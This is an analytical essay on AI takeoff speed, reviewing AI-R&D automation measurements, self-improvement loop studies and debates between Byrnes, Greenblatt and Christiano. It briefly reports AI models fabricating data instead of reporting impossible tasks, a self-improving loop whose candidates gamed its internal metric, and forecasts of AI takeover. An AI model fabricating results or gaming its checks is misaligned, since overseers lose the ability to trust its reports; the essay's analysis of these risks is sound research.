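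But even a doubled pace wouldn't prove that the loop can sustain itself, because staff, computing and other outside inputs have been growing too. Noahpinion also describes work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who agree that AI progress has accelerated but find that each unit of progress costs more than the last. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Even if AI is causing most of the recent acceleration, rising costs could stop the acceleration from continuing without more outside inputs.

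The METR report changed some forecasts. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi says that Christiano, who did most to develop the slow-takeoff view, now expects very rapid progress very soon, with a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. If Christiano is right, the most powerful systems will arrive before world output has had time to double over four years. Zvi thinks many people should have changed their minds months earlier, because the laboratories had already reported most of what METR found.

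### Whether outsiders would see it

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, and most of the others were academics. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first becomes very good at coding, then takes over parts of research and finally runs whole research projects. They agreed much less about what happens afterwards, and the academics doubted explosive growth more than the company researchers did.

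Of the 20 who gave a clear view, half expected companies to keep models that can do AI research for internal use, and only a fifth expected them to release such models publicly. The main reasons for secrecy were that a released model would help competitors and that serving customers takes up chips the company could use for research. The main reason to expect release was that companies need revenue and investors to pay for the next model.

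We can't infer from this sample what AI researchers in general believe. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, many of whom they found through papers and workshops on self-improvement, and only 25 took part. The interviews took place before Claude led any substantial share of Anthropic's research. But the disagreement about release matters for takeoff. If companies sell their best models, the rest of the economy can adopt them as they improve. If companies keep those models to themselves, most of the automation of AI research could happen while other work changes little.

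*When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that extreme scenarios may be hard to detect or rule out in advance. It says outsiders' knowledge of research automation depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies.

### What each view expects the measurements to show

An increase in feedback strength doesn't by itself favour either view. Many people who expect a slow takeoff also expect AI to take over AI research and push the loop past the threshold. By then, they expect, AI will already do a large share of other work and economic growth will have risen far above 3% a year. People who expect a fast takeoff think the loop could pass the threshold while AI still has modest effects elsewhere.

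A summary by snewman describes Davidson's account of a gradual takeoff, in which AI contributes to AI research somewhat earlier than to the broader economy. Davidson's median estimate for going from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them is 2.9 years, with an 80% interval of 0.8 to 12.5 years. His model therefore allows both a fairly long build-up and a very short one.

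*Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* argues that every company serious about winning the AI race is trying to automate AI research first, and has little reason to automate anything else except to raise or earn money. This is a reason to expect a much larger gap between AI research and other work. Research inside the laboratories would change gradually, while everyone else would see abrupt change. However, the need for money could push companies to automate much other work too, because training costs have grown so much that they may have to sell useful AI to many industries to pay for the next model.

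People who expect a fast takeoff also disagree about which systems will cause it. Some think today's kind of AI will automate AI research, while Byrnes expects the decisive system to be a different kind of AI altogether. Their expectations for the same measurements are different:

| | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff from today's kind of AI | Fast takeoff from a new kind of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback strength of today's systems | Rises towards the threshold, probably over years | Rises past the threshold, perhaps within a year or two | Levels off below the threshold |
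| AI's share of work outside the laboratories when the loop passes the threshold | Large | Small | Small |
| World economic growth at that time | Far above 3% a year | Close to 3% a year | Close to 3% a year |

Anthropic's index rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, so today's systems have taken on research work quickly. This is weak evidence against a takeoff that depends on a new kind of AI, since Byrnes could accept that language models will lead many research tasks and still expect progress to stall where new ideas are needed. If the loop passed the threshold using language models alone, that would be strong evidence against his view.

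The index is much less useful for distinguishing a slow takeoff from a fast takeoff caused by today's kind of AI, because both involve a rapid rise. Evidence from outside the laboratories helps more. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. If feedback is already more than half as strong as the threshold requires, AI research is far ahead of the rest of the economy, which is closer to the fast view's prediction. If feedback is five to ten times too weak, as Naam thinks, the rest of the economy still has time to catch up.

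Passing the threshold early wouldn't guarantee a fast takeoff either. Progress accelerates slowly just above the threshold, so the economy could adopt AI for several years before growth became extreme. To judge how fast takeoff would be, an observer would need to know how far the feedback loop was above the threshold and how much work AI was doing outside AI research.

Epoch AI's scale could help with this comparison because researchers can also apply it to other kinds of work. Suppose Claude leads 60% of Anthropic's research next year. If AI also leads 40% of the work at ordinary software companies, banks and engineering firms, that would fit a slow takeoff. If it leads only 2% there, the fast view would look much more likely, and people would know this before AI could do all the research by itself.

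## Small self-improvement loops that level off

Outsiders can't examine the feedback loop inside an AI company, but they can study smaller ones. A self-improvement loop is a procedure that repeatedly uses a model's own output to improve the model, its code or its answers. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers on such loops and related questions, about three-quarters of them posted in 2026. Chen, Wang and Qu complain that names like "self-refine", "self-reward" and "self-evolve" hide large differences in what the loops do.

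Many of these loops improve quickly and then level off. Some people conclude from this that AI improving AI has low returns and won't cause an abrupt takeoff. To judge that conclusion, we need to know what each loop was improving and why it leveled off.

### Revising an answer

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) built one of the simplest loops in *Self-Refine*. A language model answers a question. The same model is then prompted to give specific criticism of its answer, and prompted again to rewrite the answer using that criticism and all the earlier drafts. The cycle repeats until the model finds nothing to fix, or until it has run four times. In one example, the first draft of a program adds the numbers from 1 to N one at a time. The model criticizes this as slow and suggests the formula N(N+1)/2, which the next draft uses.

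Madaan and colleagues tested seven tasks on GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4. For three of the tasks they reported the score after each round, averaged over the models:

| Task | First draft | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making a program faster | 22.0 | 27.0 | 27.9 | 28.8 |
| Reversing the sentiment of a text | 33.9 | 34.9 | 36.1 | 36.8 |
| Fitting up to 30 given concepts into a sentence | 29.0 | 40.3 | 46.7 | 49.7 |

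In the sentence task the gains were 11.3, 6.4 and 3.0 points, each about half the one before. If they had kept halving, the score would have levelled off at about 53.

The loop helped much less in mathematics, adding at most 0.2 points for any model, because the models rarely noticed their mistakes. ChatGPT's feedback on its own solutions was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. When an outside source told the model that an answer was wrong, the gain rose to more than 5 points. Madaan and colleagues also examined 35 failures in mathematics and programming by hand. In 94% of them, the cause was feedback that pointed to the wrong place or proposed the wrong fix, and in the other 6% the model failed to carry out good feedback.

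Later work confirmed this weakness. An influential study by Huang and colleagues, described in a survey by Chen and colleagues, found that language models mostly can't correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes make it worse. In another experiment, models from three companies criticised their own work for ten rounds, and the amount they changed per round fell by 55%. One outside check in the third round was enough to increase the changes again. Almost every new system of this kind in the survey uses some outside signal, such as running the program or looking up a fact.

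### Training on filtered output

Revising an answer can improve that answer, but it doesn't make the model better at the next question. Other loops change the model itself. In STaR, which predates 2025, a model writes out its reasoning on many problems, and the researchers train it on the solutions that reach the right answer. The improved model then writes the next batch. Some solutions with bad reasoning still get into the training data because they reach the right answer by luck.

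Self-Rewarding Language Models, also from before 2025, describes training without an answer key. The model grades its own answers and then trains on the grades, so its grading can improve along with its answers. The danger is that it will miss the same mistakes when grading that it makes when answering. Chen and colleagues later reported that rewards based on a model's confidence reinforce the mistakes it is most confident about.

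Loops that train on their own output can also get worse. In one 2026 study, a language model practised programming and earned a reward only when its program worked. The share of problems it solved at the first attempt rose and then collapsed within a single run, sometimes almost to zero. The check was reliable, so a good checker doesn't guarantee that a loop will keep improving. A paper in *Nature* found that models trained repeatedly on their own output lose the rarer parts of what they had learned. Mixing in real data helps, but Chen and colleagues say nobody has established how little real data is enough.

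### Rewriting the agent's own code

A coding agent is a language model plus software that gives it tools and organises its work. An agent can rewrite that software much more cheaply than a company can train a new model. The idea goes back to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed a "Gödel machine" that would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that the change was an improvement. In practice such proofs are almost never possible. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test.

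Their system keeps an archive of agents, which starts with a single simple one. In each round it picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have had few offspring. The parent reads records of its attempts at programming problems, proposes a new feature, and adds it to a copy of its own code. The system then tests the new agent on ten programming tasks, and on more if it does well. Any agent that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent, because a change that looks bad at first can lead to a good one later. The line of agents that led to the eventual winner included two drops in score.

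Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. On SWE-bench, which asks agents to fix problems in real software projects, the best agent's score rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14% to 38% on a sample of 50 tasks. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the first agent scored 14.2% and the best scored 30.7%. This gain was about a third smaller than the gain on the sample, as one would expect after picking the best of many agents on a small, noisy test.

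Zhang and colleagues got their most informative result by rerunning the same search with the original agent writing every modification, so the agent making the improvements never got better. That version improved early and then quickly tapered off, while the full system kept improving. This is evidence that the improved agents were better at making improvements, which a takeoff driven by self-improvement would require.

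The full system may not have run out of gains. A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and was expensive, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer one would have kept improving. They also kept important parts of the loop fixed. The language model stayed the same throughout, and the agents couldn't change the procedure for choosing parents and managing the archive.

Other systems handle these parts of the loop differently. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by measuring how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, whose procedure for making modifications can itself be modified.

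Agents are worse at writing down what they have learned. On a benchmark that Chen and colleagues cite, task instructions written by people raised agents' success rate by 16.2 points, while those written by language models produced no measurable gain. Much of the 2026 work on agents is meant to close this gap, often by testing and revising the instructions.

### Searching for algorithms and training recipes

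Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses a language model to write many versions of a program, scores each one automatically, and builds on the best. Chen and colleagues call it the clearest existing example of AI output feeding back into AI development. It found faster routines for matrix multiplication, the main calculation in neural networks, as well as better schedules for data centres and simpler circuits for AI chips. Engineers have since used it on other Google software.

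A search like this usually reaches a limit set by the problem. A scheduling program can't recover more computing time than the data centre was wasting, so its score must eventually level off. That levelling off gives little evidence of how much the next search will find on a different problem.

The strongest counterexample in the survey is A-Evolve-Training, a 2026 system that ran the later stages of training for a model with 30 billion parameters. It proposed changes to the data and the training recipe, launched the runs, evaluated the results and selected which changes to keep. It completed four rounds over several weeks without human involvement. It scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard, placing eighth out of about 4,000, and the best human entry scored 0.87.

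During the run, candidates began to set records on the system's internal measure of progress without improving on the outside test. The system detected this and started treating high internal scores as suspect. So a loop can sometimes repair its own checker, although this one needed an outside test to find the problem. People had also chosen its goal and the range of changes it could make. Four rounds are too few to show whether its gains were shrinking.

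Automated research does worse when no quick test exists. In one study, reviewers who saw only the manuscripts rated the best AI agent's papers about as highly as the average submission to a leading machine learning conference. Reviewers who could also check the underlying work found this rating too generous. In another test, seven leading models attempted research tasks that lacked the necessary data. All seven made up data instead of reporting that the task was impossible, though some disclosed this.

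### The argument from saturation

The case for low returns is that small self-improvement loops level off and that they resemble full self-improvement, in which AI does all of AI research. If both premises are true, full self-improvement should level off too, long before it could produce an abrupt takeoff.

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) write in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that most autonomous loops saturate quickly, which is close to the first premise. This is fair for loops without an outside check but too strong as a general description. Madaan and colleagues capped their loop at four rounds, and the Darwin Gödel Machine stopped after 80 without clearly levelling off.

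The second premise is much weaker, because people held so much fixed:

| Loop | What improves | What stays fixed | What decides which changes to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Refine | One answer | The model | The model's own criticism |
| STaR | The model | The training method | Known correct answers |
| Self-Rewarding Language Models | The model, including its grading | The training method | The model's own grades |
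| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's code | The language model and the search procedure | Programming benchmarks |
| AlphaEvolve | One program | The goal of the search | An automatic score |
| A-Evolve-Training | Another model's data and training recipe | The goal and the permitted changes | Internal and outside tests |

Self-Refine uses the same model to criticise every draft, so it isn't recursive in the sense of improving the improver. Its gains shrink because the model fixes the errors it can see and is left with those it can't. This shows the limits of a fixed model correcting its own drafts, but it is very little evidence about an AI that designs a better AI.

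The Darwin Gödel Machine is a closer match, but its language model never changed. That matters in Burtsev's model of self-improvement, where research gets harder as AI approaches the limit of the current approach, at a rate of 2/(limit − current ability). Suppose ability is 0.5, the limit is 1, and the part of the recursive gain that gets through is 2. The rate of hardening is then 4 and the reproduction number R is 2/4, or 0.5, so improvements die away. If a better language model raises the limit to 2, the rate falls to 1.33 and R rises to 1.5, so the loop amplifies its own gains. These numbers are only illustrative, but AI companies do replace their base models, a step that a small loop with a frozen model leaves out.

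A loop can also stall because it has no reliable checker, even when it still produces good ideas. Chen and colleagues rank checks from strongest to weakest: formal proof checkers, running the program, models trained to judge, and a model's own confidence. They observe that loops with stronger checks have improved more, though they call this a qualitative pattern, not a measured law. Madaan and colleagues' result in mathematics fits this pattern well. With the same ability to revise, a model gained almost nothing on its own but much more once it was told which answers were wrong.

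A defender of the argument could reply that full AI research has the same limits. Chips are scarce in a large company too, and no test quickly shows whether a research direction is worth pursuing, which Chen and colleagues think is the main reason people still choose the directions. This is a good reply, and it makes the small loops relevant after all, but it supports a narrower claim, that self-improvement will be held back wherever results are hard to check. Much of AI research is easy to check, because researchers can measure whether a new training method produces a better model with the same amount of computing.

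The published loops may also be unrepresentative. A university group can afford to run a loop around someone else's model, but a large company can also train new models as part of the loop, and it may never publish the results.

### Why both views can accept the evidence

People who believe in a critical threshold expect self-improvement loops below it to level off, so a record of loops leveling off doesn't surprise them. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang interpret the record this way, but with a different threshold from Yudkowsky's. They draw on the mathematician John von Neumann, who argued that simple machines can build only machines simpler than themselves, while machines above some critical level of complexity can build ones more complex than themselves. They hypothesize that an AI may need an adequate description of its own workings before it can keep improving itself, and that current models lack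 one.

People who expect a gradual takeoff predict the same record for a different reason. They think each loop will have diminishing returns, but that better models will make loops useful for more kinds of work. Chen and colleagues suggest that mature self-improving systems may look like a growing collection of tested procedures attached to a model whose underlying ability improves much more slowly.

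If both views implied at least a 90% chance that most published loops would level off, then seeing them level off is almost no evidence for either view, since the likelihood ratio is between 0.9 and 1.1. Byrnes, who expects language models to stall regardless, would also have predicted this.

A better test would run the same loop from the beginning on each new base model, with the tasks, checker and computing budget held fixed. It would measure how quickly the gains shrink from round to round. Burtsev similarly argues that telling amplification from ordinary progress requires estimates across successive development cycles, not the slope of one benchmark.

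Suppose the first round on an early model gains 10 points, on a scale with no maximum, and each later round gains half as much as the one before. Newer models might improve the loop in either of two ways:

| Base model | Gains shrink more slowly: after 4 rounds | Gains shrink more slowly: eventually | First gain is larger: after 4 rounds | First gain is larger: eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 19 | 20 | 19 | 20 |
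| Middle | 25 | 33 | 24 | 26 |
| Late | 34 | 100 | 30 | 32 |

In the first case, each round gains 50% as much as the one before with the first model, 70% with the second and 90% with the third. In the second case, the first round gains 10, 13 and 16 points with the three models, but each later round still gains half as much as the one before. The two cases look similar after four rounds, when Madaan and colleagues stopped, but differ greatly over more rounds. If gains stopped shrinking from round to round, the loop would no longer level off.

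A result like the first case would count strongly against the claim that self-improvement has low returns. It wouldn't by itself favour a fast takeoff, since a slow one can also include self-sustaining loops. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to run comparable loops on other work, such as law and engineering. If gains almost stopped shrinking in programming and AI research but not in other work, that would favour the fast view.

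Zhang and colleagues took the best agent their system had developed for SWE-bench with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ran its code with other language models. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the evolved code raised the score from 19% to 59.5%, a larger gain than the 30 points with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With OpenAI's o3-mini, it raised the score only from 23% to 33%. These results show that the improvements carry over to other models, but they only hint at how far the loop would have gone if a newer model had run it from the start.

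In Madaan and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4 gained more from revision than the two weaker models on five of the seven tasks, while a much weaker model, Vicuna-13B, couldn't follow the procedure reliably enough to benefit. Several of those gains were measured by preference votes between the first and final drafts, so they can't show how quickly the improvements shrank for each model. Restarting the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment with every new model could show this, though each run on SWE-bench would take about two weeks.

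## The possibility of a sudden new kind of AI

AI could look ordinary until shortly before a takeoff even without a critical threshold. Byrnes claims in *Foom & Doom 1* that superintelligence will come from a kind of AI nobody has invented yet, which would also explain the sudden change. If he is right, researchers could measure the feedback inside today's AI companies perfectly and still learn almost nothing about the takeoff. He guesses that more than 95% of people working on AI safety and governance disagree with him and think language models are on a smooth path to superintelligence.

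### What language models lack

Byrnes regards the cortex, the folded outer layer of the human brain, as more or less one learning algorithm, repeated across about 100 million similar units, which starts out knowing nothing and learns from experience. The instructions for building a brain have to fit in the human genome, which is small, and evolution had little time to change them after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet this one design enabled people to invent farming, science, computers and rockets, which have no obvious connection to life on the African savannah. He concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that people could discover and run on a computer, though nobody has done so. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories of the cortex, and the simulations based on them do nothing impressive.

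Byrnes thinks language models lack this core because they get nearly all their ability from imitation. Companies train them to predict what people wrote, which quickly gives them much of what people know but doesn't teach them to go far beyond it. Children can do more than imitate. Deaf children in Nicaragua who grew up without a grammatical language created one. Byrnes says a language model trained on no grammatical text would never produce grammar.

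The cortex proves that some algorithm can learn this generally, but not that the algorithm is very different from a language model, and several readers doubted that it is. One, who had worked on models of deeper parts of the brain, thought the cortex does roughly what a language model does, and that the abilities language models lack come from elsewhere in the brain. If so, AGI would probably be a language model with some additions, and it could be developed from today's systems.

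### From the first impressive result to superintelligence

Byrnes guesses that human-level AI of the new kind would need about one gaming graphics card, even to train it from scratch. He estimates that training would take a thousandth of the computing that companies were using to train language models in 2022. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, and a thousandth of that is about 2 × 10²². In the discussion of the essay, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote that 3 × 10²³ calculations, roughly what a human brain does in a lifetime, cost about $200,000. At that price, 2 × 10²² calculations would cost about $13,000, which fits Byrnes's claim that tens of thousands of groups around the world could afford it.

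This is his least secure premise. He bases it on his opinions about what the brain computes and doesn't defend it in the essay. One reader objected that the brain has about 100 trillion connections. At one byte each, they would fill several thousand graphics cards.

Byrnes also thinks it will take very little research, perhaps 0 to 30 person-years, to get from the new AI's first impressive result to superintelligence. He reads *AI 2027* as estimating millions of person-years for the same step. He expects most of the work to come earlier, because a new algorithm will attract little attention until it does something language models can't, and they can already do a lot. He argues that an AI that gets that far without copying people has already overcome anything that might have stopped it. He compares it to AlphaZero, which learned Go by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level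 of a skilled human takes a lot of work, but getting it far beyond that takes little more. Developers could also run the new AI faster, make it larger, copy it, and merge what the copies had learned.

A sharp takeoff follows from these premises without any self-improvement. Byrnes uses a formula from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*:

rate of improvement = effort applied / difficulty of improving

People who expect language models to cause a fast takeoff think the difficulty is high and rising, but that AI researchers will make the effort rise faster. Byrnes thinks the difficulty will be low enough for ordinary effort to suffice. Fifteen people could do 30 person-years of work in two years without help from AI, and two years is his upper estimate. His lower estimate is a few weeks, in which a single training run takes the new AI past both points at once. Self-improvement would shorten only the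 end of this period. Byrnes thinks Yudkowsky overrated its importance, because an AI good enough to do excellent AI research would by then be good at everything else too.

He also expects hardly anyone to use the new AI before it becomes superintelligent. Its developers won't need customers to pay for chips, and engineers who could turn it into a product would do better to spend their time improving it. This would weaken Christiano's argument that somebody would have raised half the money six months earlier to build a weaker system that still transformed the world. If Byrnes is right, nobody has to raise much money, and the weaker system isn't worth selling.

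### Why nobody has found it already

Christiano's supporters would say that if such a powerful algorithm existed, somebody would have found it. Byrnes concedes that profitable technologies rarely go unnoticed for years after they become possible, but he offers some exceptions, including wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematics problem that has gone unsolved for well over a century despite a $1 million prize, and that might still have an elegant proof.

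The suitcase and the bat are weak examples because few people were trying hard to improve either. The Riemann hypothesis is a better one, because many brilliant people have worked on it. But a mostly complete learning algorithm may be a useful product, unlike a mostly complete proof. The objection therefore depends on whether an incomplete version of the new AI would be useful.

Byrnes also considers the reply that a new kind of AI would just be another form of machine learning. He answers that learning algorithms can differ greatly in what they achieve with the same amount of computing power. He cites a 2020 study in which two types of neural network improved along different curves as researchers added computing power. The study shows that such differences exist, but it gives little reason to expect one as large as his argument requires.

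### Whether language models get there first

If language models reach superintelligence first, the new kind of AI won't matter to takeoff. Byrnes says flatly that language models will never get there. He doesn't argue the point in the essay because, he says, people will find out quite soon.

Byrnes gives more of his reasons in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* (2026). Companies now also train language models by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a problem many times and a computer rewards the attempts that succeed. Byrnes argues that this adds much less information than imitation does. A model learns something from every word of human text, while a long attempt at a problem may show only whether the answer was right. He contrasts this with AlphaZero, which surpassed everything people had learned about Go over centuries in 72 hours of training. He says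 reinforcement learning has done nothing comparable for language models, which absorb what people have built and change it slightly at the end.

One reader replied that a small amount of information can matter a great deal. Knowing which pastry a bakery is famous for takes up space in a model but hardly affects what it can do, while a small improvement in general reasoning affects almost everything it does. Byrnes agreed that the change made models much better at what companies care about. His argument is therefore good evidence about where models' knowledge comes from, but weaker evidence about how capable they can become.

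Language models might also discover the new kind of AI themselves. Byrnes expects them to help only as other research tools have, like search engines or programming libraries. He adds that he doesn't much mind if he is wrong, because he is concerned with the danger after the discovery, whoever makes it. That is a reasonable answer about danger, but it doesn't settle how takeoff would go. Language models that could invent a new kind of AI could probably do a lot of other research too, so the world might already be changing quickly when the discovery came. The comparison to search engines has also become harder to defend since Anthropic reported that Claude leads 26% of its AI research work.

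### The case for a slower arrival

In his reply to *Foom & Doom 1*, Greenblatt accepts for the sake of argument that a new kind of AI is coming. He expects a worse version to come first, which developers might combine with language models so that it adds to existing trends. He also expects that, well over a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, somebody will use a far larger cluster of chips to train a system that can automate big parts of AI research.

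He doesn't think a simple core implies quick progress. He says a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, but getting from that core to today's systems took many years of research. Even Go programs took many years to pass through the range of human ability. He estimates that AlphaZero gained about 2 to 4 standard deviations of human skill for every tenfold increase in computing, where one standard deviation is a typical gap between a player and the average. At that rate, going from skilled to far superhuman, a gain of 5.5 standard deviations, would take 30 to 300 times more computing. He expects AI in general to gain only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase when it reaches the level of top human experts, so the same gain would take almost 40,000 times more computing.

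Byrnes had asked what obstacle could make takeoff gradual by letting the new AI do impressive things but keeping it from superintelligence, even after hundreds of person-years of work. He couldn't think of one. Greenblatt suggested that the obstacle could be inefficiency. The first versions might need 1,000 times as much computing as a human brain to match the best experts, and closing that gap would take time. Byrnes later looked into how language models had become more efficient. In a note added to the essay in July 2026, he attributes their long series of improvements to their dependence on data and computing, which the new kind wouldn't share.

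They also disagreed about whether imitation could make early versions useful. Greenblatt said developers would train the new AI on human text as well, to get results sooner. Byrnes replied that a person who automatically repeated whatever others said in the same situation would learn less, since learning often begins with noticing that you don't understand. He thought a mixture of the two approaches would be no better than a language model, and he limited his claim to AI that does impressive things language models can't. He compared language models to the older Go programs and the new AI to AlphaGo. Greenblatt pointed out that this comparison fits a different scenario, in which language models first do a large share of human work and a new system then overtakes them within a year or two, using vast amounts of computing.

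Another commenter argued from evolution, which keeps only changes that help at the time. If the brain's algorithm consists of, say, 20 innovations, each was probably useful when it appeared, so AI researchers who found a few of them should also have something useful. Someone replied that people copying a finished brain might find the parts in a different order, and that a copied steam engine may do nothing until the last piece is in place. This reply is fair, but it applies only if researchers copy the brain closely. They might instead find useful parts by experiment, as they did with language models.

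Greenblatt gave a 3% chance to an extreme version of Byrnes's scenario, in which a small team with fewer than 32 leading AI chips goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any larger group has built powerful AI. He gave about a 10% chance to a less extreme jump, equal to at least two years of ordinary AI progress, happening before AI can fully automate AI research. He thought people working on AI safety underrated that possibility.

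### What would count against Byrnes beforehand

Byrnes predicts that no language model will ever build a billion-dollar company unaided, but this prediction might not be tested until very late. One reader remarked that nearly everyone with a job has a manager who assigns tasks and keeps the larger project on track, so most people couldn't build such a company unaided either. Language models could do most paid work, and most AI research, without being able to do this.

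Byrnes discussed coding agents in an interview in early 2026, after they had improved sharply. The interviewer, a lifelong programmer, said he hardly looked at his own code any more and would pay $20,000 a month for a tool that cost him $200. Byrnes hadn't installed one, but he believed the reports. He said he had never had a firm expectation, but supposed the agents' abilities would have surprised him if he had been forced to guess beforehand. He attributed their success to the enormous amount of code available for training and the billions of dollars a year that companies spend on specialised data and practice environments, much of it for programming. He warned against generalising from coding to everything else.

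Byrnes's surprise should count against his view a little. Suppose he would have given agents this good a 30% chance by 2026, and someone who expects language models to reach AGI would have given them 60%. The likelihood ratio would then be 2 to 1 against his view. But he didn't record a forecast, so nobody can calculate the actual ratio.

He also stopped saying that language models would "plateau", noting that chess programs keep getting better at chess without learning to do anything else. He now says language models can't keep building new ideas on top of other new ideas for months or years, as people did when they invented mathematics. He expects that millions of them sealed in a box for thousands of years would not develop a civilisation's worth of knowledge. Nobody can run that experiment, but he suggested smaller ones. He could spend a year inventing a strange programming language,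 keep it off the internet, and see whether a coding agent used it as well as he did. Or researchers could give a very fast language model a month to practise controlling an oddly shaped robot body with a joystick, without reinforcement learning. He expected language models to do badly at both, though he wasn't certain about the programming language.

These tests are much better than the billion-dollar company test because researchers could run them now, though here too a success would be much more informative than a failure.

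When the interviewer asked whether AI would soon take over 80% of salaried jobs, Byrnes said he would bet against it, without much confidence, and that he expected catastrophe or utopia before mass unemployment. If language models were doing most paid work while people were still in charge, that would be strong evidence against his view of language models. It would also mean that AI short of superintelligence had transformed the world, as Christiano predicted, even if a new kind of AI arrived later.

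In the discussion of *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL*, Byrnes admitted that his view of language models is tricky to turn into concrete predictions. He was confident only about extreme cases, such as inventing technology centuries ahead of ours and colonising the galaxy. As indirect evidence, he pointed out that people can still mostly follow the reasoning that language models write out. He compared this with a teenager who spends years becoming a leading mathematician and whose later notes would make no sense to her younger self. Since the models' notes haven't changed like that, he infers that reinforcement learning hasn't transformed them. A reader objected that a model could think in new ways and still write in familiar words, as human experts often do. Readable reasoning is therefore only weak support for Byrnes, but if the notes became unreadable because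 the models had developed concepts of their own, that would be serious evidence against his account.

Evidence about the new AI itself is harder to get, because Byrnes expects it to stay obscure until at most two years before superintelligence. If a new kind of AI did impressive things language models couldn't, and people then used it for five years without it becoming superintelligent, he would be wrong about how little research separates those two stages. Until such an AI appears, the only evidence is the passage of time. If he spread his probability evenly over his range of 5 to 25 years from 2025, reaching 2035 without AGI would favor the view that it will never come over his by only 4 to 3. Reaching 2045 without it would favor that view by 4 to 1.

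## Economic effects before full automation

Economic growth is the best-known proposed sign because Christiano wrote it into his definition. In a slow takeoff, world output doubles over four years before it first doubles within one. On the reading used here, the four years must end before the one-year doubling starts, which is how both AI Impacts and Christiano apply the test. If the four years could include that year, almost every takeoff would count as slow, since output that doubles in the last year of an interval has usually at least doubled over the whole interval.

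### How the test treats smooth growth

*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* argues that gradual progress in AI could fail this test. AI output might grow steadily for years while too small to affect total output, then overtake the rest of the economy within a short time.

Christiano replied with a simple model. Suppose AI is a perfect substitute for people, so that a unit of AI output is worth the same as a unit of human output and neither makes the other more productive. World output is then the sum of the two. Hold human output at 1 and let AI output, a, multiply by a fixed factor g every year. World output doubles over the next year once

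1 + g × a = 2 × (1 + a)

which means that a = 1/(g − 2). If g is 3, the doubling starts when AI output equals human output, at 1 each. World output is 2, and a year later it is 1 + 3 = 4. Four years before the doubling started, AI output was 1/81 and world output was 1.012. It grew in those four years by a factor of 2/1.012, or 1.98, which just misses a doubling.

The table gives the growth of world output in the four years before the first one-year doubling, for three values of g.

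| AI output each year | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Growth factor, years 1–4 | Year 5 | Takeoff by the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 2.5-fold | 7% | 17% | 36% | 67% | 2.85 | 100% | Slow |
| Grows 3-fold | 2% | 7% | 20% | 50% | 1.98 | 100% | Fast, barely |
| Grows 4-fold | 1% | 2% | 9% | 33% | 1.50 | 100% | Fast |

In the 2.5-fold case, the first four-year doubling ends about eight months before the one-year doubling starts. If AI output only doubled each year, world output would never quite double within a single year.

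AI output follows a smooth curve in every row, so the test measures how quickly it grows, not whether it jumps. The dividing line is AI output growing just under 3-fold a year. If human output also grows by an ordinary 3% a year, the line moves to about 3.2-fold. The 3-fold case then passes, because total output grows by a factor of about 2.2 over the preceding four years. Christiano had this extra growth in mind when he said those four years would bring more than a doubling.

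The 4-fold row is a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition, but people living through it would see growth of 9% and then 33% before the doubling year, and Yudkowsky does not expect such growth beforehand. A takeoff can therefore be fast by that definition and still be much closer to Christiano's picture than to Yudkowsky's.

Christiano accepted that his test might favor a fast takeoff. When he replied, he thought AI's economic output was growing more than threefold a year, and he raised his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to between 40% and 50%. Almost all of that probability was for worlds close to the boundary between fast and slow takeoff. He gave less than 10% to "teleportation" scenarios far from it.

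He also listed reasons reality would differ from the model. Takeoff would be slower because factories and computers take time to build, doubling the number of researchers doesn't double the research, and investment in AI can't keep growing at its recent pace once it reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. But much of the AI workforce might do AI research, which few people do now. If half of all AI output went back into AI research, progress could speed up when AI was doing the work of millions of people, long before it did the work of billions.

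This last possibility also makes output harder to measure. National accounts would record AI research at roughly what companies paid for it, however much it was worth later. Christiano thought takeoff would probably be fast under some ways of valuing that research and slow under others.

### Bottlenecks between tasks

The model treats AI as a complete worker, but current systems do some parts of a job and not others. According to the bottleneck argument, the parts AI can't do limit total output, so AI has little visible effect on output until it can do nearly everything. Computer scientists call the same idea Amdahl's law. If a program spends a tenth of its time on a step that nobody can speed up, it can never run more than ten times as fast, however much the other steps improve.

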